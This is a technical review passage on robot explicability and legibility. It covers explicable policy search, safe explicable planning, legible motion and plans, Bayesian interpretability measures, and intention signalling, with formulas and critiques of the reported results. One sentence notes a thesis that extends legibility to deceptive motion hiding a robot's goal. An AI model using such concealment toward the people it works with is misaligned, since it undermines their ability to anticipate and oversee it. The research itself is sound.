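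Suppose an observer expects a drone to fly straight with probability 0.9 and in a curve with probability 0.1. A drone that always flies in a curve has a divergence of 2.30, one that flies each way half the time has 0.51, and one that always flies straight has 0.11. Only a drone that flies in a curve one time in ten reaches 0. Gong and Zhang intend this because they want each behaviour to be as frequent as the person expects. But a drone that flies straight every time is unlikely to puzzle an observer.

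The derivation turns this objective into an ordinary learning problem:

1. Write the probability of a trajectory as a product. For the robot, with $\rho(s_0)$ as the probability of the starting state, it is $p_R(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t T_R(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. For the person, replace $T_R$ and $\pi$ with $T_R^H$ and the expected policy $\pi^H$.
2. Take the logarithm of the ratio. The products become sums and $\rho(s_0)$ cancels, which leaves
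$$-D_{KL} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log T_R^H + \log \pi^H - \log T_R - \log \pi\Big].$$
3. Replace the two unknown terms with a single function, $u^H = \log T_R^H + \log \pi^H$. This is the surrogate reward. The robot needs only the sum, so it never has to learn the person's beliefs and desires separately.
4. On average, $-\log T_R$ and $-\log \pi$ are entropies, which measure how random the environment and the policy are.
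5. Add everything to the designer's reward. The robot now maximises the return from $r_R + \lambda\,(u^H + \mathcal{H}_{T_R} + \mathcal{H}_\pi)$.

The last step is an approximation because the robot discounts the added terms as it does ordinary rewards. The surrogate reward depends only on the current state and action, while $\log T_R^H$ also depends on the next state, so the surrogate can match that term only on average.

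To learn $u^H$, the robot shows people pairs of short trajectory segments, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and asks which is more expected. The model of their answers is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{\exp \sum_{\sigma_1} u^H}{\exp \sum_{\sigma_1} u^H + \exp \sum_{\sigma_2} u^H}.$$

If the surrogate rewards add up to −1 for one segment and −3 for the other, the model predicts that people will choose the first with probability 0.88. A neural network adjusts $u^H$ to make the actual answers as probable as possible. The robot alternates between gathering experience, asking for comparisons and improving its policy.

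These comparisons don't fully determine $u^H$. If two segments have the same length, adding 1 to the surrogate reward of every step leaves the prediction unchanged, but it could make the robot take longer over its task. Gong and Zhang therefore normalise the learned rewards, so the effect of $\lambda$ depends partly on how they normalise them. They tune $\lambda$ by hand for each task.

The environment entropy also rewards the robot for going where outcomes are more random, because its choice of action matters less there and a mismatch with the expected policy is harder to notice. A designer may not want the robot to favor an icy road for this reason.

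The method also assumes that people's false beliefs don't easily change as they watch the robot. Active explicable planning, described earlier, assumes the opposite.

### A pit, ice and sand

Gong and Zhang tested the method on four continuous navigation tasks with simulated observers. The robot starts in the upper left corner and must reach a goal for a reward of 100, while falling into a pit brings a penalty of 100. In two tasks, the observer wrongly believes that the robot is more likely to fall in when it is near the pit. In the other two, the robot can take an icy or a sandy route, and the observer believes that it slips on ice and handles sand well. In fact, it handles ice well, but on sand it easily gets stuck in one task and is only slow in the other.

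The team compared their method with three others. Soft actor-critic (SAC) maximises only the designer's reward. Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (DRLHP) learns only from the comparisons. Policy shaping multiplies the action probabilities of two policies, one trained on the designer's reward and the other on the comparisons. Each cell below gives the average return over 100 runs, followed by the reported explicability score.

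| Task | Explicable policy search | SAC | DRLHP | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit, original position | 95.5 / 94.9 | 97.5 / 92.6 | 74.5 / 73.0 | 93.9 / 89.2 |
| Pit, one block lower | 94.1 / 92.1 | 95.7 / 91.0 | 23.3 / 20.9 | 95.6 / 90.7 |
| Robot gets stuck on sand | 96.8 / 94.7 | 94.5 / 91.9 | −50.8 / −50.8 | −178.8 / −181.5 |
| Robot is slow on sand | 92.4 / 92.2 | 93.3 / 90.8 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 90.1 / 90.1 |

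In the pit tasks, the explicable policy takes a detour that reduces the return by about 2%. It takes the ice, against the observer's expectation, when the sand would trap it, but accepts the sand when the sand would only delay it. Policy shaping can't distinguish between being trapped and being delayed. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, their normalised product is 0.5 for each, so the robot has no basis for choosing between them.

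The explicability scores in the table can't fit the definition, though. A negative divergence is never above 0, but most of these scores are close to 90 and closely follow the returns. Each reported value is probably the sum of the return and the explicability score. Subtracting the return leaves a value of zero or below in every cell, as the definition requires. In the original pit task, for example, it leaves −0.7 for explicable policy search and −4.9 for SAC.

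On this reading, explicable policy search was the most explicable method in both pit tasks but not in the sand tasks, where it scored −2.1 and −0.2 and DRLHP scored −0.03 both times. This makes sense, since DRLHP aims only to match expectations, but it contradicts Gong and Zhang's claim that their method had the highest explicability score on all four tasks.

### A car on a sleety road

The human study used a simulated car on a motorway. The car in front brakes suddenly on a sleety day, when braking works poorly and steering into the next lane is safer. The team kept training answers from 14 people, 12 of whom expected the brakes to work well despite the sleet. Other participants then watched the three learned policies and rated them from 1 to 10, and 11 of the responses were valid.

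| Policy | Behaviour | Mean rating | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable policy search | brakes, then changes lane | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| SAC | changes lane at once | 5.0 | 11.9 |
| DRLHP | brakes and stays in lane | 5.9 | 9.6 |

The explicable policy earned about 8% less than the best return and got the highest rating. People rated the car that came dangerously close to the one in front slightly higher than the car that avoided it most efficiently. A robot that learned only from these people's ratings would have become more dangerous.

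Gong and Zhang's test found a significant difference among the three policies ($p = 0.037$), but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the test treated the 33 ratings as independent although each participant rated all three. They report no separate test of explicable policy search against DRLHP. It is also unclear what participants judged. The main paper describes training questions about which behaviour was more expected, but in the appendix Gong and Zhang write that participants chose their "preferred behavior", which may well not be the behaviour they expected.

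The safe result on sleet depended on the choice of $\lambda$, which was 2. In the navigation tasks, higher values moved the robot's behaviour closer to what the person expected. The objective does not prevent a large enough $\lambda$ from making the car brake and stay in its lane.

### Setting a minimum return

*Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) replaces the weight with a limit. Its example is a robot that hands a box to a person. The person expects the box at a nearby spot, next to a cup. If the cup is empty, the robot should do as expected. If the cup is full, knocking it over could cause an electric shock, so the robot should put the box somewhere else.

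The method assumes that the designer knows both $M_R$ and $M_R^H$. It measures explicability by the return a policy would have in $M_R^H$, since a person who expects rational behaviour should expect policies with high returns. With $V^\pi(s)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, the robot solves

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{M_R^H}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{M_R}(s) \geq \delta \, V^*_{M_R}(s) \;\text{ for every state } s.$$

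$V^*_{M_R}$ is the best possible return in $M_R$, and the designer chooses $\delta$, which is above 0 and at most 1.

Suppose the best return is 10 and $\delta$ is 0.8, so a policy needs a return of at least 8. Three candidates have returns of 9, 8 and 7, with explicability scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. The candidate with a return of 7 is the most explicable but falls below the limit, so the robot chooses the more explicable of the other two, which has a return of 8. If it instead maximised return plus $\lambda$ times explicability, it would choose the same policy for $\lambda$ between 3.3 and 6.7, but above 6.7 it would choose the one with a return of 7. Kulkarni and colleagues' cost budget worked in a similar way for plans.

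Because the limit applies in every state, the robot can't make up for a dangerous situation later with good performance elsewhere. But there may no longer be a single best policy, since one policy can be more explicable from the kitchen and another from the hall. The solution is therefore a Pareto set of policies. A permitted policy belongs to this set if every other permitted policy that is more explicable from one state is less explicable from another.

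The limit works as intended only if the best return is positive. If the best return from some state is −10, then 80% of it is −8, which even the best policy can't reach. The designer could add a constant to every reward, but that would change what "80% of the best return" means.

To find the Pareto set, the team first removes any action that would break the limit even if the robot behaved perfectly afterwards. Their exact search starts from the best policy in $M_R$, replaces one action at a time with one that is no better, and abandons a branch when its policy breaks the limit. A faster, greedy search starts from the same policy, makes only changes that raise the return in $M_R^H$ and respect the limit, and returns a single policy.

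The exact search is slow. A small grid beside a cliff, with 16 states that matter and four actions in each, has about 4.3 billion policies. With $\delta = 0.9$, the exact search evaluated about 149,000 of them in 90 minutes and found a Pareto set of three policies. The greedy search evaluated 19 in less than a second. For larger tasks, the team grouped similar states and made the robot choose the same action throughout each group. Their optimality and safety proofs then hold only if the same action is right for every state in a group.

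In the cliff tasks, the robot can walk safely along the edge, but the observer thinks it might slip. Under the safe explicable policies, the robot stays some distance from the edge but doesn't take the longest detour. In another game, the robot collects coins in a cave while a monster chases it, and the observer overestimates the risk of going near the monster. With $\delta = 0.9$, the robot following the policy selected by the exact method collected both coins and stayed away from the monster, whereas the observer expected it to collect only one.

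In all of these simulations, the observer is more cautious than necessary, so the limit mainly stops the robot from wasting effort. The simulations don't test the case that motivates the method, in which a person expects something dangerous. A demonstration with a physical robot comes closer to that case. A user expected a napkin beside her plate, but a vase of water blocked the robot's arm. With $\delta = 0.85$, the robot moved its base round the vase and put the napkin where she expected it. With $\delta = 0.8$, it moved the vase out of the way first. The team did not collect ratings from users.

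### Safety costs as separate limits

A low return is not always a sign of danger, and a high return doesn't guarantee safety. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, first posted in 2025, therefore separate the two. They also extend the approach to continuous tasks in which the robot learns by trial and error. The robot looks for

$$\max_\pi J_{u^H}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{r_R}(\pi) \geq d_0, \qquad J_{C_i}(\pi) \leq d_i.$$

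$J$ is an expected total under the true dynamics. The robot maximises the total surrogate reward while keeping its return above $d_0$ and each safety cost $C_i$, such as a penalty for collisions, below its limit $d_i$. When a car joins a motorway, one limit can enforce a minimum distance from other cars and another can prevent wasteful acceleration. Within those limits, the car merges as quickly as its passenger expects.

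This objective leaves out the two entropy terms from explicable policy search, so the robot favours the most expected trajectories instead of trying to match the whole distribution of expected behaviour. The drone from the earlier example would do best by always flying straight, which seems closer to what an observer would want.

The team adapts constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method that improves a policy in small steps. If $x$ is the change in the policy's parameters, each step solves

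$$\max_x \; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_0 - b_0^\top x \leq 0, \quad c_1 + b_1^\top x \leq 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top H x \leq \varepsilon.$$

The vector $g$ estimates how the change affects explicability, while $b_0$ and $b_1$ estimate how it affects the return and the safety cost. The value $c_0$ is how far the current return falls short of its limit, and $c_1$ is how far the current cost exceeds its limit. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the estimates are reliable only near it. The team describes CPO as handling a single limit, so they derive a solution for two. If the current policy already breaks a limit, the robot stops pursuing explicability and takes a step that reduces the violation.

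For a planner, only the finished policy has to be safe. A robot that learns by acting can also cause damage while it learns, so the method checks the safety limits at every update. These checks rely on estimates that contain errors, and an update that looks safe may still violate the limits, so the method includes a recovery step for such cases.

### What the learning tests found

The first experiment used a simulated task in which a robot must reach a goal. The user doesn't know that some areas are hazardous and wrongly thinks certain boxes are fragile. The baselines were a policy that pursued only the task, one that pursued only the user's expectations, and explicable policy search with $\lambda = 2$. Over eight runs, only the proposed method respected the safety limit. In the illustrated trajectories, it avoided both the boxes and the hazards, whereas the task-only policy pushed a box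 aside and the other two crossed hazardous ground.

None of the three comparison methods had a safety limit, so this result mainly confirms that a robot needs one. A second task is a better test of the formulation, because every version had the same limit on collisions with moving obstacles. The user expected the robot to press two buttons on its way to a goal, although the detour lowered its return.

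| Version | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Full method | pressed the nearer button, then went to the goal |
| No minimum return | pressed both buttons |
| No minimum return, but return added to the objective with a weight | pressed the nearer button and wandered |

All three avoided the obstacles in the illustrated runs, but only the full method kept its return close to the required minimum of 0. The collision limit was 2.5, so the robot could satisfy it and still run into something occasionally.

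The physical test used a UR5 robot arm that passed cups to a user at a table. The user expected the arm to place the cups nearby, but a glass was in the way. The policy that followed only the user's expectations knocked the glass over (the team had replaced it with an empty plastic bottle). The version without a minimum return lifted the glass out of the way and then placed the cup. The full method gently pushed the glass aside, which took fewer movements.

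No human observers took part in these tests. The team also assumed that the robot had already learned $u^H$, so the tests don't show how well the method works with a surrogate reward learned from real feedback. The team reports the simulation results as learning curves, without a table of final values.

### What the limits guarantee

Both methods limit averages, so a policy can meet the limits and still occasionally end in disaster. Suppose a route past a cliff returns 94 if the robot arrives and −100 if it falls. With $\delta = 0.9$, the robot may choose any policy with an expected return of at least 84.6, which allows a fall in up to 4.8% of runs. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang suggest a stricter limit for one of their cliff tasks. They divide the return of the longest safe detour, 90, by the best return, 94, to get 0.957. That would still allow a fall in about 2% of runs.

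A separate cost for falls makes the risk easier to control, but the limit still applies to an average. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that individual runs may violate stricter criteria, and they suggest shielding, a technique for safe reinforcement learning, as a possible remedy. They also warn that there may be no policy that satisfies the limits on both safety and return. The designer then has to relax the minimum return, which they describe as difficult.

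The planning method's proofs assume that $M_R$ is correct. The learning method estimates returns and costs from experience, so it doesn't need a correct description of the dynamics in advance, but the designer must still define the reward and the safety costs. *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch* (Sreedharan and Mechergui, 2024) points out that researchers don't even have a clear definition of a misspecified reward, and tries to build one from the user's beliefs about the agent.

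A mistake in $M_R$ can make the limit harmful. For example, the delivery robot's model had no penalty for spilled drinks. Suppose stacking cups on devices has a return of 10 in $M_R$ and the separate trips that people expect have a return of 7. With $\delta = 0.8$, separate trips fall below the limit, so the robot must reject them even though they are both expected and safe.

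## Behaviour that shows which goal the agent is pursuing

The explicable planners and policies described so far mostly assume that the observer knows the agent's goal, but someone who shares a table with a robot arm often doesn't. When the arm starts to move, they have to guess which object it is reaching for before they can safely reach for another. The arm can make guessing easier by taking a path that shows its target early.

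### Reaching for one of two cups

Dragan and colleagues base their model of legible motion on the principle of rational action, the idea that people expect others to pursue goals efficiently. An observer who expects this can use Bayes' rule to infer a goal from a movement. Suppose the robot has moved from $s$ to $q$ along the path $\bar{\xi}$. In slightly adapted notation, the probability that it is heading for goal $G$ is

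$$P(G \mid \bar{\xi}) \propto P(G)\, e^{-\beta\,[\,C(\bar{\xi}) + V_G(q) - V_G(s)\,]}.$$

$P(G)$ is the probability the observer gave this goal beforehand, $C(\bar{\xi})$ is the cost of the path so far, and $V_G$ is the lowest cost of reaching $G$ from a given point. The bracket is the size of the detour, which is the minimum extra cost of reaching $G$ after this path instead of going there directly. The observer considers a goal unlikely if the detour would be large, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the observer expects the robot to be efficient.

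The legibility of a whole path is the probability of the true goal, $G_R$, averaged over the movement:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G_R \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t.$$

The weight $f$ falls to zero at time $T$, when the movement ends, so a path scores well only if it reveals its target early.

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of a robot hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and the hand has to pick up the left one. The straight path is 41.2 cm long. A bent path first goes to a point 20 cm ahead and 15 cm to the left and then turns in towards the cup, which takes 45.6 cm. If cost is length in centimetres, $\beta$ is 0.2 and both cups are equally likely at first, the observer gives the left cup these probabilities:

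| Distance moved forward | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 20 cm | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 30 cm | 0.88 | 0.95 |

With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the three points, the straight path has a legibility of 0.67 and the bent path 0.82. On the bent path, the hand travels 11% further, and the observer is 91% sure of its target by the halfway point.

This formula sets no limit on how far the motion can be exaggerated, because the distance already covered counts equally against both cups and cancels out when the observer compares them. If the hand swings out to a point 40 cm to the left, the path grows to 80.8 cm and the probability at the halfway point rises to 0.97. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore confines the search to a "trust region", which stops the motion from becoming too surprising. In the paper's studies with novice users, legibility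 rose significantly within the region. Outside it, the motion became confusing and people were significantly less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

Within these limits, legible motion seems to help people work with a robot. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested predictable and legible motion in a physical collaboration task and reported better performance and more trust and comfort. The thesis also extends the formula to deceptive motion, which hides the robot's goal.

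### From paths to plans

In task planning, a planner can compute the lowest-cost plan for each possible goal. Ramírez and Geffner used this to recognise goals in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010). For each candidate goal, a planner finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't, and the difference in cost determines how likely the goal is. A legible planner runs this calculation on its own plans and picks one from which an observer would infer the right goal.

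Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, do this for any task written in PDDL. Some earlier legible planners, they point out, gave the robot and the observer the same model. Their method computes legibility in $M_R^H$ and cost in $M_R$:

1. Ask a diverse planner, which generates many different plans for one problem, for $k$ plans that reach the true goal in $M_R$.
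2. Translate these plans and all the candidate goals into $M_R^H$.
3. Take the first action of a plan, then the first two, and so on. For each of these beginnings $\bar{\pi}$ and each candidate goal $g$, compute
$$R(\bar{\pi}, g) = \frac{\text{cost of the cheapest plan for } g}{\text{cost of the cheapest plan for } g \text{ that contains } \bar{\pi}}.$$
4. Convert these ratios into probabilities with $P(g \mid \bar{\pi}) \propto P(g)\, e^{R(\bar{\pi}, g)/\tau}$, where a low $\tau$ makes the observer draw firmer conclusions.
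5. Score each beginning by how close these probabilities come to certainty about the true goal, and average the scores over the plan.
6. Return the plan with the highest average after subtracting $\gamma$ times its length.

The robot from the introduction moves across floor tiles. The charging station is two tiles to the right and one up, and the doorway is two tiles up. In this version, the robot may turn back. If it first steps right, it can still reach the station in the minimum three steps, so $R$ is 1. Reaching the doorway would take four steps instead of two, so $R$ is 0.5. With equal priors and $\tau = 0.25$, the observer gives the station a probability of 0.88. If the robot first steps up, each goal has a probability of 0.5.

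If the robot steps up and straight back down, it adds two steps to either trip, but the ratio favours the station only because it is further away. $R$ becomes 3/5 for the station and 2/4 for the doorway, and the station's probability rises to 0.60. A measure based on the difference in cost, like the one for motion, would leave it at 0.5.

Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine standard planning domains, with ten problems each and four candidate goals per problem. The table compares the plan it chose from 200 candidates with the optimal plan when the observer saw every action in full. In each cell, the first number is the ratio of the two plans' legibility and the second is the ratio of their lengths. (The caption in the paper swaps these two labels.)

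| Domain | No length penalty | $\gamma = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 / 3.21 | 1.43 / 1.17 |
| Blocksworld | 2.44 / 6.24 | 1.24 / 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 / 1.30 | 1.16 / 1.08 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 / 1.26 | 1.16 / 1.11 |
| Satellite | 1.38 / 1.34 | 1.20 / 1.20 |
| Campus | 1.32 / 1.10 | 1.26 / 1.10 |
| Miconic | 1.08 / 1.20 | 1.04 / 1.05 |
| Grid | 1.03 / 1.35 | 1.00 / 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

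The extra plan length needed to improve legibility varies widely between domains. In Campus, a plan 10% longer is 32% more legible, while in Grid a plan 35% longer is only 3% more legible. Persiani and Hellström write that they could always raise legibility by lengthening the plan, but for Intrusion detection the method found no improvement among the 200 candidates. The very long plans in Logistics and Blocksworld contain loops of actions that raise legibility without limit. The side effect of the ratio may be one cause of these loops. A length penalty of $\gamma = 0.1$ removes the loops, but it also removes nearly all the gains in legibility. The largest remaining gain is 8%, in Campus.

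It is also unclear how much a gain of 1.32 helps an observer. The team compares the observer's probabilities with the true goal using cross-entropy, which falls as the match improves, but doesn't explain how it turns this into a score that rises. The figures can be used to rank plans, but readers can't convert them into the observer's chance of guessing the goal correctly.

Further tests dropped between 20% and 80% of the actions and their details to simulate observers who miss part of what happens. As the observer missed more, the gain without a length penalty fell from 3.08 to 1.15 in Logistics but rose from 1.00 to 1.16 in Intrusion detection. Persiani and Hellström suspect that missing information matters less in domains where certain actions serve only one goal, but they conclude that legibility is difficult to predict.

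The method is probably older than the 2026 version of the paper. An undated manuscript by Persiani and Hellström with the same title is on a Umeå University website, and the 2026 version cites no work newer than 2020. It is unclear whether a conference or journal ever published the paper.

### What people actually infer

No people took part in these tests, and Persiani and Hellström leave open whether human observers expect efficiency as their model observer does. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024), another version of their paper on partners who infer an agent's intentions, provides some evidence. They showed 200 online workers the recorded moves of earlier players in a small grid and asked which of two goals each player was heading for. The workers were right 59.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

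The team then tried to predict the workers' answers. A model of an observer who expects the shortest path matched 49.8% of them, no better than chance. A model of an observer who expects the kind of moves people actually make, which the team learned from other players, matched 57.6%. Both did worse than always predicting that the worker would be right. Efficiency was evidently a poor guide to people's inferences in this game, but the recorded players often strayed from the shortest path, so observers may well expect more efficiency from a robot.

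The team then trained policies to make their goals easy to infer. Besides the reward for reaching its goal, the agent received a bonus that depended on one of the two observer models. In a harder grid with two players, 200 workers each saw 30 scenarios and named the goal after four to eight moves. Another 400 workers did a similar task in the simpler grid. In both grids, people identified the goal more accurately with the policy trained on the learned observer model than with the one trained on the efficient observer. The difference in the harder grid was significant at the 0.0001 level. Because both policies received a bonus for clarity, the comparison doesn't show how much the bonus itself helped.

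Yu and colleagues call these policies "explicable", but by the definitions used here they are legible, because their purpose is to reveal an unknown goal. The bonus as printed, however, fits "explicable" better. It is proportional to $\log \pi(a \mid s, g)$, which measures how likely the action is if the observer already knows the goal. An action with a probability of 0.9 under both goals would get a larger bonus than one with a probability of 0.5 under the true goal and 0.05 under the other. Yet only the second action helps an observer infer the goal, raising the probability of the true goal from 0.5 to 0.91. A bonus for legibility should instead use the probability of the goal given the actions.

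An agent can also learn to show its goal because doing so helps it do better. In one layout of the team's collaborative game, the agent that took account of people's beliefs moved up at the start to signal that its goal was the star, and 10 of its 12 human partners went to the star too. An agent trained only with copies of itself moved down, which fitted either goal, and 5 of 13 partners ended up at the same goal as the agent. The team picked this layout to illustrate a large difference. In another layout, both agents waited for the human to commit to a goal first and did about equally well.

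### One observer, three measures

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, derive explicability, legibility and predictability from a single model of the observer. As in the 2020 account by the same group, the observer considers several models of the robot and also $M^0$, the hypothesis that none of them is right. After seeing the beginning of a plan, $\bar{\pi}$, the observer updates the probability of each. With $\hat{\pi}$ for the rest of the plan, the three scores are

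$$E = \sum_{M \neq M^0} P(M \mid \bar{\pi}), \qquad L = \sum_{\substack{M \neq M^0 \\ g(M) = g(M_R)}} P(M \mid \bar{\pi}), \qquad \text{Pred} = \sum_{M} P(\hat{\pi} \mid \bar{\pi}, M)\, P(M \mid \bar{\pi}).$$

Explicability, $E$, is the observer's confidence that at least one of their own models accounts for the behaviour. Legibility, $L$, is the same confidence, restricted to models that have the robot's real goal, $g(M_R)$. Predictability is the probability the observer gives to what the robot will do next, whichever model is right. The paper prints the prior $P(M)$ in the formula for predictability, but the calculation needs the updated probability. Legibility can also apply to something other than the goal, such as whether the robot can climb stairs.

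The paper's example is an office robot that can move down, left or right but never revisits a cell. It is delivering coffee. A floor manager thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail, though other tasks are possible. One route is optimal for both deliveries, so it is explicable but does not show which one the robot is making. Another is optimal only for coffee, so it is both explicable and legible. A third leads to a corridor that the robot would most likely follow on either delivery. Once the robot is there, the manager can foresee its next steps but cannot tell which delivery it is making, so this route is predictable but not legible.

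Earlier definitions are special cases of this account in which the observer considers fewer possibilities. If the observer considers only one model and $M^0$, the first score becomes the usual notion of explicability, so earlier research on explicability assumed that the observer did not question the goal. If the observer considers several goals but not $M^0$, the second score becomes legibility as Dragan and colleagues defined it, and research on legibility assumed that the observer did not doubt the list of goals. The older form of predictability requires an observer who considers only the correct model, without $M^0$.

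The probabilities also account for how many good alternatives the observer knows, which a plan distance doesn't. Suppose two observers each expect a different shortest route, and the robot's route is equally far from both. If the second observer also knows several other routes that are nearly as good, the robot's choice should surprise that observer more, because the robot passed up a larger number of sensible options.

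### When a clear signal looks like a fault

The office robot has a fourth route, a long detour that would be absurd for delivering coffee and even more absurd for delivering mail. The route scores well on the older definition of legibility because it makes coffee a far more likely goal than mail, but it is also highly inexplicable. The manager may or may not learn anything from it, depending on whether they consider that both of their guesses could be wrong.

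The two cups show how much depends on this assumption. Suppose the observer gives $M^0$ a prior of 0.05 and divides the rest equally between the cups. Suppose also that $M^0$ gives every path a tenth of the likelihood that a cup gives to the shortest path towards it. Halfway through the movement, the probabilities are:

| Path | Length | Left cup, if $M^0$ is ruled out | Left cup, with $M^0$ | $M^0$ |
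|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 41.2 cm | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Bent | 45.6 cm | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Wide swing | 80.8 cm | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

An observer who is certain that the robot wants one of the cups sees the wide swing as the clearest signal of the three, but an observer with a slight doubt concludes that something else is going on. The distance already covered no longer cancels out, because it makes both cups less likely but does not affect $M^0$. Here $M^0$ becomes more likely than the left cup once the detour exceeds about 23 cm. If its prior were only 1 in 10,000, the threshold would be about 54 cm, and the wide swing would still work as a signal. $M^0$ therefore limits the detour as the trust region does, but the limit follows from the observer's doubt.

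Sreedharan and colleagues summarise this as "Inexplicable plans are also illegible." This follows from the formulas, since $L$ sums only some of the probabilities in $E$ and so can never exceed it. A milder conflict remains even with $M^0$, because the bent path is more legible than the straight one but slightly less explicable.

The 2021 paper leaves most of its user testing to later work, but two other findings are consistent with an observer who has some doubt. In the group's 2020 experiment, a roundabout route led most people to reject both of the goals they knew about. Dragan and Srinivasa also observed a loss of confidence outside their trust region.

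These observers don't expect the robot to consider what they think. Someone who knows that the robot is trying to show its goal may accept a strange detour as a signal, but the robot would then have to reason about what that person believes it is trying to communicate. A robot that can speak could say which cup it wants instead of taking the detour.

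## Deciding when to state an intention, and what to say

A robot that states its intentions can keep its best plan, but it would be tiresome to work with if it announced every action. It needs a way to decide which actions to comment on, when to do so and what to say.

*Behavior Explanation as Intention Signaling in Human-Robot Teaming* (Gong and Zhang, 2018) treats deciding when to state an intention, and what to say, as a search problem. In its method, called intention signalling, the robot predicts which of its actions a person won't understand, then searches for the timing and content that make its plan easiest to follow.

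In their main example, a person asks a robot for a cup of coffee and expects it to go to the kitchen. The robot first drives to a locker in the living room, where someone put the coffee maker after its last use. The trip looks odd until the robot comes back with the coffee maker. In the pair's earlier workshop paper, *Robot Signaling its Intentions in Human-Robot Teaming*, the robot prevents the confusion by saying "I am gonna move to the living room to fetch the coffee maker" before setting off.

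### Why people relabel earlier actions

Gong and Zhang use the same kind of task labels as Zhang and colleagues but allow only one per action. The person waiting for coffee can't label the robot's trip to the living room at first, but labels it "make coffee" once the robot picks up the coffee maker.

In the linear-chain conditional random field of the earlier method, a later action can influence an earlier label only through all the labels in between. Gong and Zhang use a skip-chain conditional random field, which adds direct links between distant actions:

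$$P(l \mid \pi) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_t \Psi_t(l_t, l_{t-1}, \pi) \prod_{(u,v) \in C} \Psi_{uv}(l_u, l_v, \pi).$$

Each $\Psi$ is a positive number that measures how well the labels fit together, and $Z$ turns the products into probabilities. The first product covers neighbouring labels. The second covers the extra links in $C$, which run from the inexplicable action $u$ to other actions $v$ whose tasks the robot might announce. A link's strength depends on the two labels and the distance between the actions, because people remember only a limited stretch of a plan.

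Suppose the evidence from the trip itself adds up to a weight of 2 for "no label" and 1 for "make coffee". The probability of "make coffee" is $e^1/(e^1 + e^2) = 0.27$. Suppose also that a link adds a weight of 2 when two actions a few steps apart have the same label. If the person labels a later action "make coffee", the trip's weight for that label rises from 1 to 3, and its probability rises to 0.73.

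To learn such links, the program needs examples in which people changed their minds. Gong and Zhang record each of these plans twice, once with the original label and once with the revised label and the link. When the robot names the later task in advance, the person can make the same revision without waiting for the coffee maker to appear.

### Scoring an announcement

In a plan of six actions, $a_0$ to $a_5$, the model might predict a label for every action except the third, $a_2$. Just before $a_2$, the robot could say that it will do $a_2$ to achieve $T_3$ and then $T_4$, the tasks that $a_3$ and $a_4$ serve.

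The labels of $a_0$ and $a_1$ are fixed, because the person has already seen those actions. The announcement fixes the labels of $a_3$ and $a_4$. That leaves $a_2$ and $a_5$ open, and the signalling score is the probability that every open action gets a label:

$$s = P(\text{all open actions have a task label} \mid \text{earlier labels}, \text{announced tasks}, \pi).$$

The program computes the score by adding up the probabilities of all labellings in which both open actions have a task. It then divides this sum by the total for all labellings that agree with the fixed labels, including those that leave one or both open actions blank. If the first sum is 0.040 and the second is 0.050, the score is 0.8.

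The robot can also make its announcement before $a_1$, and the announcement can then change the label the person gives $a_1$ too. This helps when the person would otherwise give $a_1$ a label that makes $a_2$ harder to understand.

### Searching over timing and content

The robot's options grow quickly with the number of actions in its plan. With six task labels, an announcement can give each action one of the six or leave it out, so there are seven possibilities per action. A plan of n actions therefore has 7^n − 1 possible announcements, excluding the one that mentions no task.

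| Robot speaks | Actions whose task it can name | Possible announcements |
|---|---|---|
| just before $a_2$ | $a_3, a_4, a_5$ | $7^3 - 1 = 342$ |
| just before $a_1$ | $a_1, a_3, a_4, a_5$ | $7^4 - 1 = 2{,}400$ |
| just before $a_0$ | $a_0, a_1, a_3, a_4, a_5$ | $7^5 - 1 = 16{,}806$ |

This short plan has 19,548 candidate announcements, and each additional action multiplies the number by about seven. Gong and Zhang therefore let the robot name only the tasks of the three actions after the inexplicable one, which leaves 342 candidates for each timing. They also consider only the last three timings, because they assume a very early announcement won't help. This caps the total at 1,026 for a plan of any length, and their program finds the best announcement in a few seconds.

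(Their printed limit on timing, $i - 3 \leq t_s < i$ for an inexplicable action $a_i$, would rule out speaking just before $a_i$, which is what the robot does in their own example. The workshop paper numbers each moment by the action before it, so the limit probably comes from there.)

The program turns the winning candidate into a sentence of the form "I will [action] in order to achieve [task] and then [task]". If no announcement makes the action explicable, the robot says only what it is about to do. For a plan with several inexplicable actions, the program can search for all the announcements together or handle the actions one at a time.

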